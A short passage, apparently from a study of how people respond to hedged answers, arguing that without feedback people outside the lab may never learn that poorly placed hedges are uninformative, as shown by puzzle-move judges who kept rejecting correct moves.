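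Outside the laboratory, people may be slower to learn that a hedge is uninformative, or may never learn it. Someone who asks for the year of a minor treaty seldom finds out whether the answer was right, so they have little evidence that the hedge was uninformative. The participants who judged puzzle moves also had no feedback, and they kept treating poorly placed hedges as a reason to reject correct moves.
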